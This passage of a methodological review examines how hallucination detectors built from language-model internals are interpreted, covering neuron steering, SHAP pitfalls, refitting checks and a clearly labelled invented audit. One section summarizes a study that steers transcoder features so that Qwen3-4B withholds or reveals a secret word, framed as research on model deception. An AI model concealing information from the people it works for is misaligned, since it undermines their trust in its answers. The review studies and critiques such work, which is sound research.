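They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the contributions and selected the neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand. Across six monitored models, a classifier using the selected neurons labeled 70 to 84 percent of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56 to 68 percent for one using the same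 number of random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, adopted a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor increased. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it.

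This is better evidence than a detector's weights, but it supports a different claim, because none of the four tests measures whether a model gives fewer false answers to ordinary factual questions. The researchers compared the selected neurons with random ones only for detection, so the steering results don't show how much of the effect was specific to the selected neurons. They acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

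Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.811 for Gemma on TriviaQA. But when they set the nine selected neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. In MedGemma, suppressing seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

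The researchers take these small, statistically significant drops as evidence that the neurons play a causal role. But removing neurons that produce false answers should raise accuracy. The scoring may partly explain the drops, because the judge marks refusals as incorrect. If suppression made Gemma say "I don't know" more often, accuracy could have fallen even with fewer hallucinations. Counting false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

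They also found that the selection was not unique. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that was not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often led to a different selection.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, asked whether such neurons could be used to correct medical hallucinations. They tested three medical language models and one general-purpose model on four sets of medical questions. They ranked each neuron in a layer by its AUROC as a detector on its own, whether its activation rose or fell with hallucination, and trained probes on the highest-ranked neurons. The table compares these probes with ones trained on 500 random neurons and on the whole layer. The last column, calculated from the paper's hallucination counts, shows how well a detector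 would do if it used only the dataset each question came from.

| Monitored model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Selecting neurons helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50 of them. Once it used about 300, randomly chosen neurons did just as well. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is spread across many neurons that carry similar information.

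For PMC-LLaMA, however, much of the signal may reflect which dataset a question came from. The model hallucinated on 75 percent of the questions in one exam dataset but only 7 percent of those in an artificial dataset, so a detector could nearly match the probe just by recognizing the kind of question. Detectors trained and tested within a single exam dataset had AUROCs of only about 0.60 and 0.59 for PMC-LLaMA, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for Llama. Llama's internals therefore clearly contained information beyond the dataset's identity.

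The researchers altered the neurons with the highest contribution scores. They also tried steering along the main direction of variation in the activations and along the average difference in activations between hallucinated and correct answers. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering.

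Some of those comparisons had little chance of finding an effect. Llama hallucinated on only 89 questions in the artificial dataset, which leaves about 18 in the 20 percent of data held out for testing. The researchers argue that the steering was not too weak, because accuracy stayed flat as they increased its strength. But every strength they tried could have been too weak. They could have checked this by using the same strengths to steer toward a behavior that steering is known to produce, such as answering in French.

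These results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance instead of factual accuracy and selected neurons from every layer instead of one. A model that is less eager to comply might reject more false premises and still not know the right dose of a drug. Together, the three studies provide much stronger support for using neurons to detect hallucinations than for changing those neurons to prevent them.

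### Do the best features for detection also change behavior?

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared the two uses directly on ten language models and 15 tasks. Each task was built around a concept chosen in advance, such as the gender of a pronoun or the language of a text. For gender, they took the same sentence with "she" and with "he" and looked for a direction that separated the two versions.

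They built these directions from three kinds of signal: the activations, and two kinds of gradient, which measure how much the model's prediction error would change if each activation or each weight changed slightly. The detection score reflects how well a direction identifies the concept. The intervention score averages how far the target word's probability rises when they strengthen the direction and how far it falls when they weaken it.

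Gradients gave the strongest interventions, although detection worked best with activations. Replacing activations with activation gradients while keeping the rest of the method the same made steering about twice as effective. Sparse autoencoder features gave the weakest interventions, with an average score of 0.050, or 5 percentage points of probability.

The earlier example, in which u and c both reveal the coming answer but the model uses only u, shows how this can happen. Activations before "yes" and "no" answers differ equally in u and c, so steering along that difference changes both by the same amount. Changing c has no effect on the output, so that half of the steering is wasted, and the gradient for c is zero.

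Part of the gradients' advantage comes from the design of the test, because the gradients are based on the target word's probability, which is also what the intervention score measures. Timing also seems to explain part of the gap. Activations can distinguish "she" from "he" only after the word appears in the text, while steering has to work before the model produces it. When the researchers selected autoencoder features from the point before the word, the average intervention score rose to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods' scores.

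None of the tasks involved hallucination, but the result matters to anyone who wants to use a SHAP chart to steer a model. The chart describes a detector trained on activations, so it tends to highlight features that are good for detection.

A feature's label has the same limitation if it comes from the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues distinguish "input features", which reflect the model's input, from "output features", which promote particular words in its output. In Gemma 2, few features scored highly as both. One feature responded to "primary", and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". When a feature that promoted "hair" was steered at moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

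Even a feature that affects the output may not do so consistently. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts, compared the changes in next-token scores, and found that few features pushed the output in a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps a model copy words from the prompt, since removing it should make a different word less likely each time. Averaging over prompts can therefore make a feature's effect look small even when it is large in each prompt.

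They also point out a problem with ablating autoencoder features. The reconstruction never matches the hidden state exactly, so comparing the unmodified model with a reconstruction that lacks a feature measures the reconstruction error along with the feature's effect. They instead compare reconstructions with and without the feature. Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoided the problem by subtracting the feature from the original hidden state.

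### A case where steering worked

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) selected features partly by steering them. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing a hidden state. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers.

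They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. If Qwen withheld the word, they counted the response as deceptive. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they traced connected features with labels about secrecy or negation. They kept the 112 features for which steering switched a response from revealing the word to withholding it, or the reverse.

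They then steered the ten features that occurred most often across 100 prompts. Weakening these features made Qwen reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made Qwen withhold the word in 21 percent of the cases where it had revealed it. Both effects were larger than those of steering random groups of ten other features from the list.

That comparison favored the chosen features. The researchers had chosen the ten that appeared most often, and the method multiplies a feature's existing activation, so it does nothing to a feature whose activation is zero. A second comparison is fairer because it used only features from the top ten. Weakening two central ones, labeled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", succeeded every time, while weakening pairs of the other eight succeeded 45.8 percent of the time on average. The reported p-value of less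 than 0.001 is too low, because with only 28 control pairs, a pair would outperform all of them by chance about once in 29 attempts.

The results show that these features can influence whether Qwen reveals the word. They are weaker evidence about deception, since Qwen was following an instruction to keep the word confidential. Strengthening the features also caused Qwen to reveal the word in half of the responses that had originally withheld it, which should not happen if stronger features simply made Qwen more secretive.

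The strength of the steering may explain this. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times the original activation, which multiplies it by 6 or by −4. Transcoder features are normally zero or positive, so multiplying by −4 goes beyond switching a feature off and pushes the model into a state it would never reach by itself. They tested only this strength, which they note as a limitation.

### Abnormal activations and alternative circuits

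Many interventions can push activations outside their normal range. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why compliance sometimes fell as they amplified the neurons further. Setting a component to zero can be just as abnormal if its output is usually between 8 and 12. Patching uses a value that the model computed on another input, but combining it with the current input's other activations can still create a state that never occurs naturally, like the hybrid examples in interventional SHAP.

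Drechsel and Herbold limited how much steering could worsen ordinary next-word prediction. They required 1/(1 + average loss) to stay at or above 99 percent of its original value, so a loss of 3 could rise only to about 3.04.

A successful intervention also does not show that the model has only one way to produce a behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues represented GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that could identify the indirect object when all the others were set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every test.

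In this respect, circuits resemble the Rashomon set of equally good detectors. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. The researchers also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7 percent of the time by itself.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed those three connections from the otherwise intact GPT-2. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Testing them only one at a time would have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered. The same could be true of feature 17,491 in the earlier study of GPT-2. Ablating several of the "keys" features together would have been a stronger test.

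The researchers argue that the alternative circuits are all active when GPT-2 runs normally. Their evidence is less convincing here, because the full model may not rely on a set of connections that works in isolation. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second circuit, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

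## Which checks can tell a sound explanation from a misleading one?

Interventions require access to the monitored model, and most detector studies do not include any. Several easier checks need only the recorded features and the labels. They can't show that a component produces hallucinations, but they can show that a chart assigns importance to the wrong feature, or that the detector does little more than measure answer length.

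### Comparing the detector with one that uses no internals

The first check is to train a second detector on information that is easy to get, such as an answer's length, the position of a passage in it, and the model's confidence in its output. Confidence comes from token probabilities, which are strictly speaking internals, but some services return them along with the text. A detector that needs attention weights or hidden states should therefore do better. Both detectors should use the same answers and equally flexible classifiers. A third detector then uses both kinds of information:

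gain = AUROC(baseline + internals) − AUROC(baseline)

According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length often matches or beats more sophisticated hallucination detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a detector using only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it to just 0.858. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), however, uncertainty scores had no consistent relationship with length, even though one model hallucinated in 27 percent of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85 percent of the longest fifth on one dataset.

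*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* compares attention features with a baseline of output entropy and output probability. The monitored models, two sizes of Qwen2.5, solved school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

| Problems and model size | Baseline AUROC | AUROC with the attention method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
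| MATH-500, 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The gain is largest where the baseline is weakest, and the baseline does not include length. This omission is serious because the detector's weights suggest that it may partly measure length. The maximum attention entropy has a positive weight and the average has a negative one, so the detector responds to something like the gap between them. A longer answer can widen this gap without the sudden loss of focus that the researchers infer from a high maximum. Suppose a model with a 100-token prompt always spreads its attention evenly. In a 100-token answer, the maximum entropy is 5.3 and the average is 5.0. In a 900-token answer, they are 6.9 and 6.2. The gap more than doubles, although attention stays even throughout.

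The confidence interval for the largest gain, 0.057 to 0.095, is also probably too narrow. It comes from 50 training and test splits of the same 254 problems, so the results are not independent.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) builds a much stronger baseline that combines the answer's content, format and full text with the prompt, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The paper tests it on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the monitored model had to recall identifiers from a catalog, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. For these, the first version of the baseline used only the chosen option, not the full response.

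| Task and monitored model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states were better detectors on the recall task, but they added the least there. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifiers in the answer already had an AUROC of 0.983. It may have relied partly on memorizing fake identifiers, since the same ones could appear in the training and test data.

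The largest gain in the table fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the researchers gave the baseline Llama's full response, which usually explained its multiple-choice answer. About a third of the apparent contribution of hidden states was therefore available from text that the first baseline had left out.

The choice of classifier for the baseline also matters. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. Boosted trees using 11 features of the text, such as how often the reasoning mentioned checking or backtracking, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, so the probe fell short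 of the 0.05 margin at both sizes. It would have passed at both sizes if the best baseline had been a logistic regression on the same text features, which scored 0.75 and 0.74.

They also tried to locate the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. A rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution was within two steps of the right answer in 46.9 percent of cases. A probe trained for this task on the smaller model reached 46.3 percent and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states may contain some further information.

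Another test shows how much label errors can matter. The classifier used transcoder activations to distinguish problems that Qwen3 could not solve from problems on which an initially promising attempt had gone wrong. It beat the best baseline by 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger one. After the researchers removed problems with suspect labels, the gains rose to 0.065 and 0.083.

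For the smaller model, the classifier's lead grew because the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.618 to 0.578, while the classifier's fell less, from 0.667 to 0.643. The wording of a question may have helped the baseline predict grading errors, for example if the grader often mishandled yes-or-no questions. The researchers note another possibility, that the removed problems included unsolvable ones that were easy to recognize from their text. Repeating the comparison without doubtful labels is therefore worthwhile even when the first result looks clear.

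This check tests all the internal features together, so a detector can pass it and still have a misleading chart. As with BEACON, failing it doesn't prove that the internals lack information about hallucination.

### Refitting without a feature

To test a single feature, a researcher can remove it, train the detector again and measure how much worse it predicts. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave out covariates". For feature j,

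LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

where Y is the label, μ is the best prediction from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without feature j. For a hallucination detector, the loss in AUROC on new answers is a practical substitute. Unlike shuffling, refitting does not create impossible combinations of features. It catches a feature that has a long bar but that the detector could easily do without.

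LOCO is easy to misread when features are correlated. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) explains that in a linear model, a feature's LOCO is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. If the coefficient and variance are both 1, LOCO is 1 when the feature is independent of the others. With one other feature and a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.19, and for an exact copy it is zero. The zero means that the feature is replaceable, but readers may think it means that the feature is uninformative.

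Verdinelli and Wasserman show that Shapley values do not solve this problem, although some researchers have suggested that they do. The version they study divides up predictive accuracy instead of the detector's score. Suppose the label depends on one feature with coefficient β, and the data contain d identical copies of it. LOCO gives every copy zero, and the Shapley value gives each one β²/d, which is also close to zero when d is large. Like conditional SHAP, this version can also give credit to a feature with a coefficient of zero.

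They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of a feature's variance that the other features can't predict, which recovers the squared coefficient in a linear model. But at a correlation of 0.98, this means dividing by about 0.04, so any estimation error becomes 25 times as large. They also consider measures that remove the effect of correlation altogether, but these have the same weakness as interventional SHAP, because they depend on predictions for combinations of features that rarely occur.

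For tree-based detectors, a small drop in performance after refitting without a feature may reflect a poor fit or a replaceable feature. In a simulation with 21 features, ordinary random forests increasingly underestimated LOCO (in its rescaled form) as the correlation rose, because they fitted the relationship poorly. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to the remaining errors, largely avoided this.

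LOCO also fails to expose suppressors, because removing one makes the detector worse. Comparing the feature directly with the label, or computing a pattern, can help catch this error.

If removing one feature has no effect, the next step is to remove its closest correlate too. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest adding features to the removed group one at a time, starting with the most correlated, and refitting each time. If the loss stays near zero for two features and jumps at the third, the three probably share information that the rest of the data does not contain.

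### Giving credit to a whole group

SHAP can also treat correlated features as a unit. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the usual formula with groups in place of single features:

φ(G) = Σ [ |T|! × (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

Here g is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every set T of groups that leaves out G. All the features in a group become available together, so the formula does not divide credit among them.

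Treating duplicate features as one group corrects their effect on conditional SHAP. In the earlier example with two copies of an unused feature, x₁ received 0.8 and each copy received 0.6. If the copies form one group, x₁ gets 1.1 and the group gets 0.9, the same values as with a single copy. Adding the copies' separate values gives 1.2 instead.

Jullum and colleagues prove that adding up conditional SHAP values gives the same result as the group formula if the groups are independent and the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In simulations with ten features, the two results differed more as the correlation between groups increased. With some nonlinear classifiers that combined features from different groups, they differed considerably even without correlation. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) uses a similar discrepancy, based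 on prediction accuracy, to measure complex interactions between groups.

Grouping also saves computation. Sorting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of about 35 trillion.

There is no single correct way to group features. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping them by meaning or by correlation, and trying more than one grouping. For a detector built on internals, features could be grouped by layer in one chart and by what they measure in another. If a conclusion appears in only one chart, it depends on the grouping.

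A group score can't show which feature in the group matters, and it can hide a suppressor. Grouping x₁ and x₂ in the perfect detector credits the pair with the entire score. One accurate bar replaces two misleadingly long ones, but the chart no longer shows that one of the two features is unrelated to hallucination.

### Planting a known answer

None of these checks shows whether the attribution method can find the right feature in data like the researcher's own. To test that, the researcher has to already know which feature is right.

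A researcher can test an attribution method by keeping the recorded features and replacing the real labels with artificial ones. For example, they could make the hallucination label depend only on attention entropy in layer 14, plus some noise, then train a detector and compute SHAP values. If layer 16 often ranks highest, the method can't reliably identify individual layers in this dataset. Chen, Janizek and colleagues did something similar when they combined real gene activity with a simulated drug response.

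Testing with the real features preserves their correlations, which entirely artificial data may lack. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that many tests with known answers avoid realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features. A method can pass such a test and still fail when the features are overlapping measures of attention.

The choice of artificial rule matters too. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on several kinds of simulated tables and found that none was best on all of them. A researcher should therefore try more than one rule, including one that depends on a combination of features and one with a suppressor. Whether the suppressor should receive credit depends on which claim the chart is meant to support.

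Haufe and colleagues call such tests only "partial validation", because no simulation covers everything in real data. A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a method can't find layer 14 when the label depends only on that layer, a chart that highlights layer 14 with the real labels is weak evidence about that layer.

### Finding a detector's shortcuts

Attribution works well when the question is about the detector and someone can verify the answer. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) describes LeaPR, a method in which a language model writes hundreds of short programs that each turn a text or image into one number, and a random forest uses these numbers as features. As with hand-crafted features, anyone can read the formula for each one, although these features do not come from a language model's internals.

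One LeaPR classifier distinguished AI-written essays, stories and news articles from human ones with an F1 of 0.988. SHAP showed that one of its three most important features was the share of quotation marks that were curly instead of straight. Another of the three also measured types of quotation mark and was strongly correlated with the first.

A plot showed that the first feature was useful because human texts mostly used one kind of quotation mark throughout, while AI-written texts often mixed two kinds. This difference could reflect people's device settings more than how they write. It is also easy to remove with a text editor, so converting every mark to the same kind and rerunning the classifier would be a good test of how much it depends on this shortcut.

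The plot was also a better check than the feature's AUROC would have been. Human texts clustered at both ends of the scale and AI-written texts were spread across it, so the feature could have an AUROC near 0.5 and still be very useful to a random forest.

Poesia and Sampaio found another shortcut in a classifier that sorted photographs into land birds and water birds. The classifier correctly identified every land bird shown on land, but only 84 percent of those shown against water. For one of the errors, two of the top three features by SHAP value were programs written to detect vegetation. The difference in accuracy is important evidence of the shortcut because, in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, attributions alone could not distinguish a real shortcut from a merely prominent feature.

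### Auditing an invented detector

The following detector and all its numbers are invented. A team has 600 answers from one monitored model, half of them hallucinated, and trains a logistic regression on six features in two correlated groups. Three features measure attention entropy in neighboring layers and have pairwise correlations of about 0.98. The other three summarize output confidence and have absolute pairwise correlations of about 0.9. The detector's AUROC is 0.798.

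| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP (invented) |
|---|---|
| Attention entropy, layer 15 | 0.44 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.24 |
| Average token probability | 0.22 |
| Average output entropy | 0.18 |
| Attention entropy, layer 14 | 0.06 |
| Attention entropy, layer 16 | 0.03 |

The team's draft says that "attention entropy in layer 15 drives hallucination". The team then applies the checks in order:

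| Check | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Baseline of answer length and output confidence | AUROC 0.783; adding the attention features raises it to 0.800 |
| Refitting without layer 15 | AUROC falls by 0.001 |
| Refitting without all three attention features | AUROC falls by 0.038 |
| Refitting without all three confidence features | AUROC falls by 0.060 |
| Grouped SHAP | Attention 0.52, confidence 0.62 |
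| Artificial labels that depend only on layer 14 | Layer 14 ranks first in 70 of 100 runs; the attention group ranks first in 98 |

The attention features seem to improve only slightly on the baseline, with a gain of 0.017. Resampling the questions gives a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.032 for the gain, and removing answers with doubtful labels changes the gain to 0.015.

Refitting shows that the remaining features can replace layer 15 but not the attention group. Removing the attention group lowers performance by 0.038, while adding it to the baseline raises performance by only 0.017. The gain is smaller because the baseline includes answer length, which the original detector lacks, and length can evidently replace part of what the attention features contribute.

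In the grouped chart, confidence moves ahead of attention. The team also retrains the detector on 20 new samples of the questions. Confidence leads in 18 of them, but the top attention feature does not always come from the same layer. The results with artificial labels also suggest that, with these data, SHAP usually finds the right group but often picks the wrong layer.

The team still has to rule out a suppressor. The average of the three attention features has an AUROC of 0.74 on its own, and 0.65 among answers of similar length, so attention entropy is related to hallucination in these data. The word "drives" has to go, because nobody has changed the monitored model's attention and counted the hallucinations. The authors could defend this sentence instead:

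In 600 answers from one monitored model, adding attention entropy from layers 14 to 16, as a group, to answer length and output confidence slightly improved hallucination detection (AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.800; 95 percent interval for the gain, 0.002 to 0.032).
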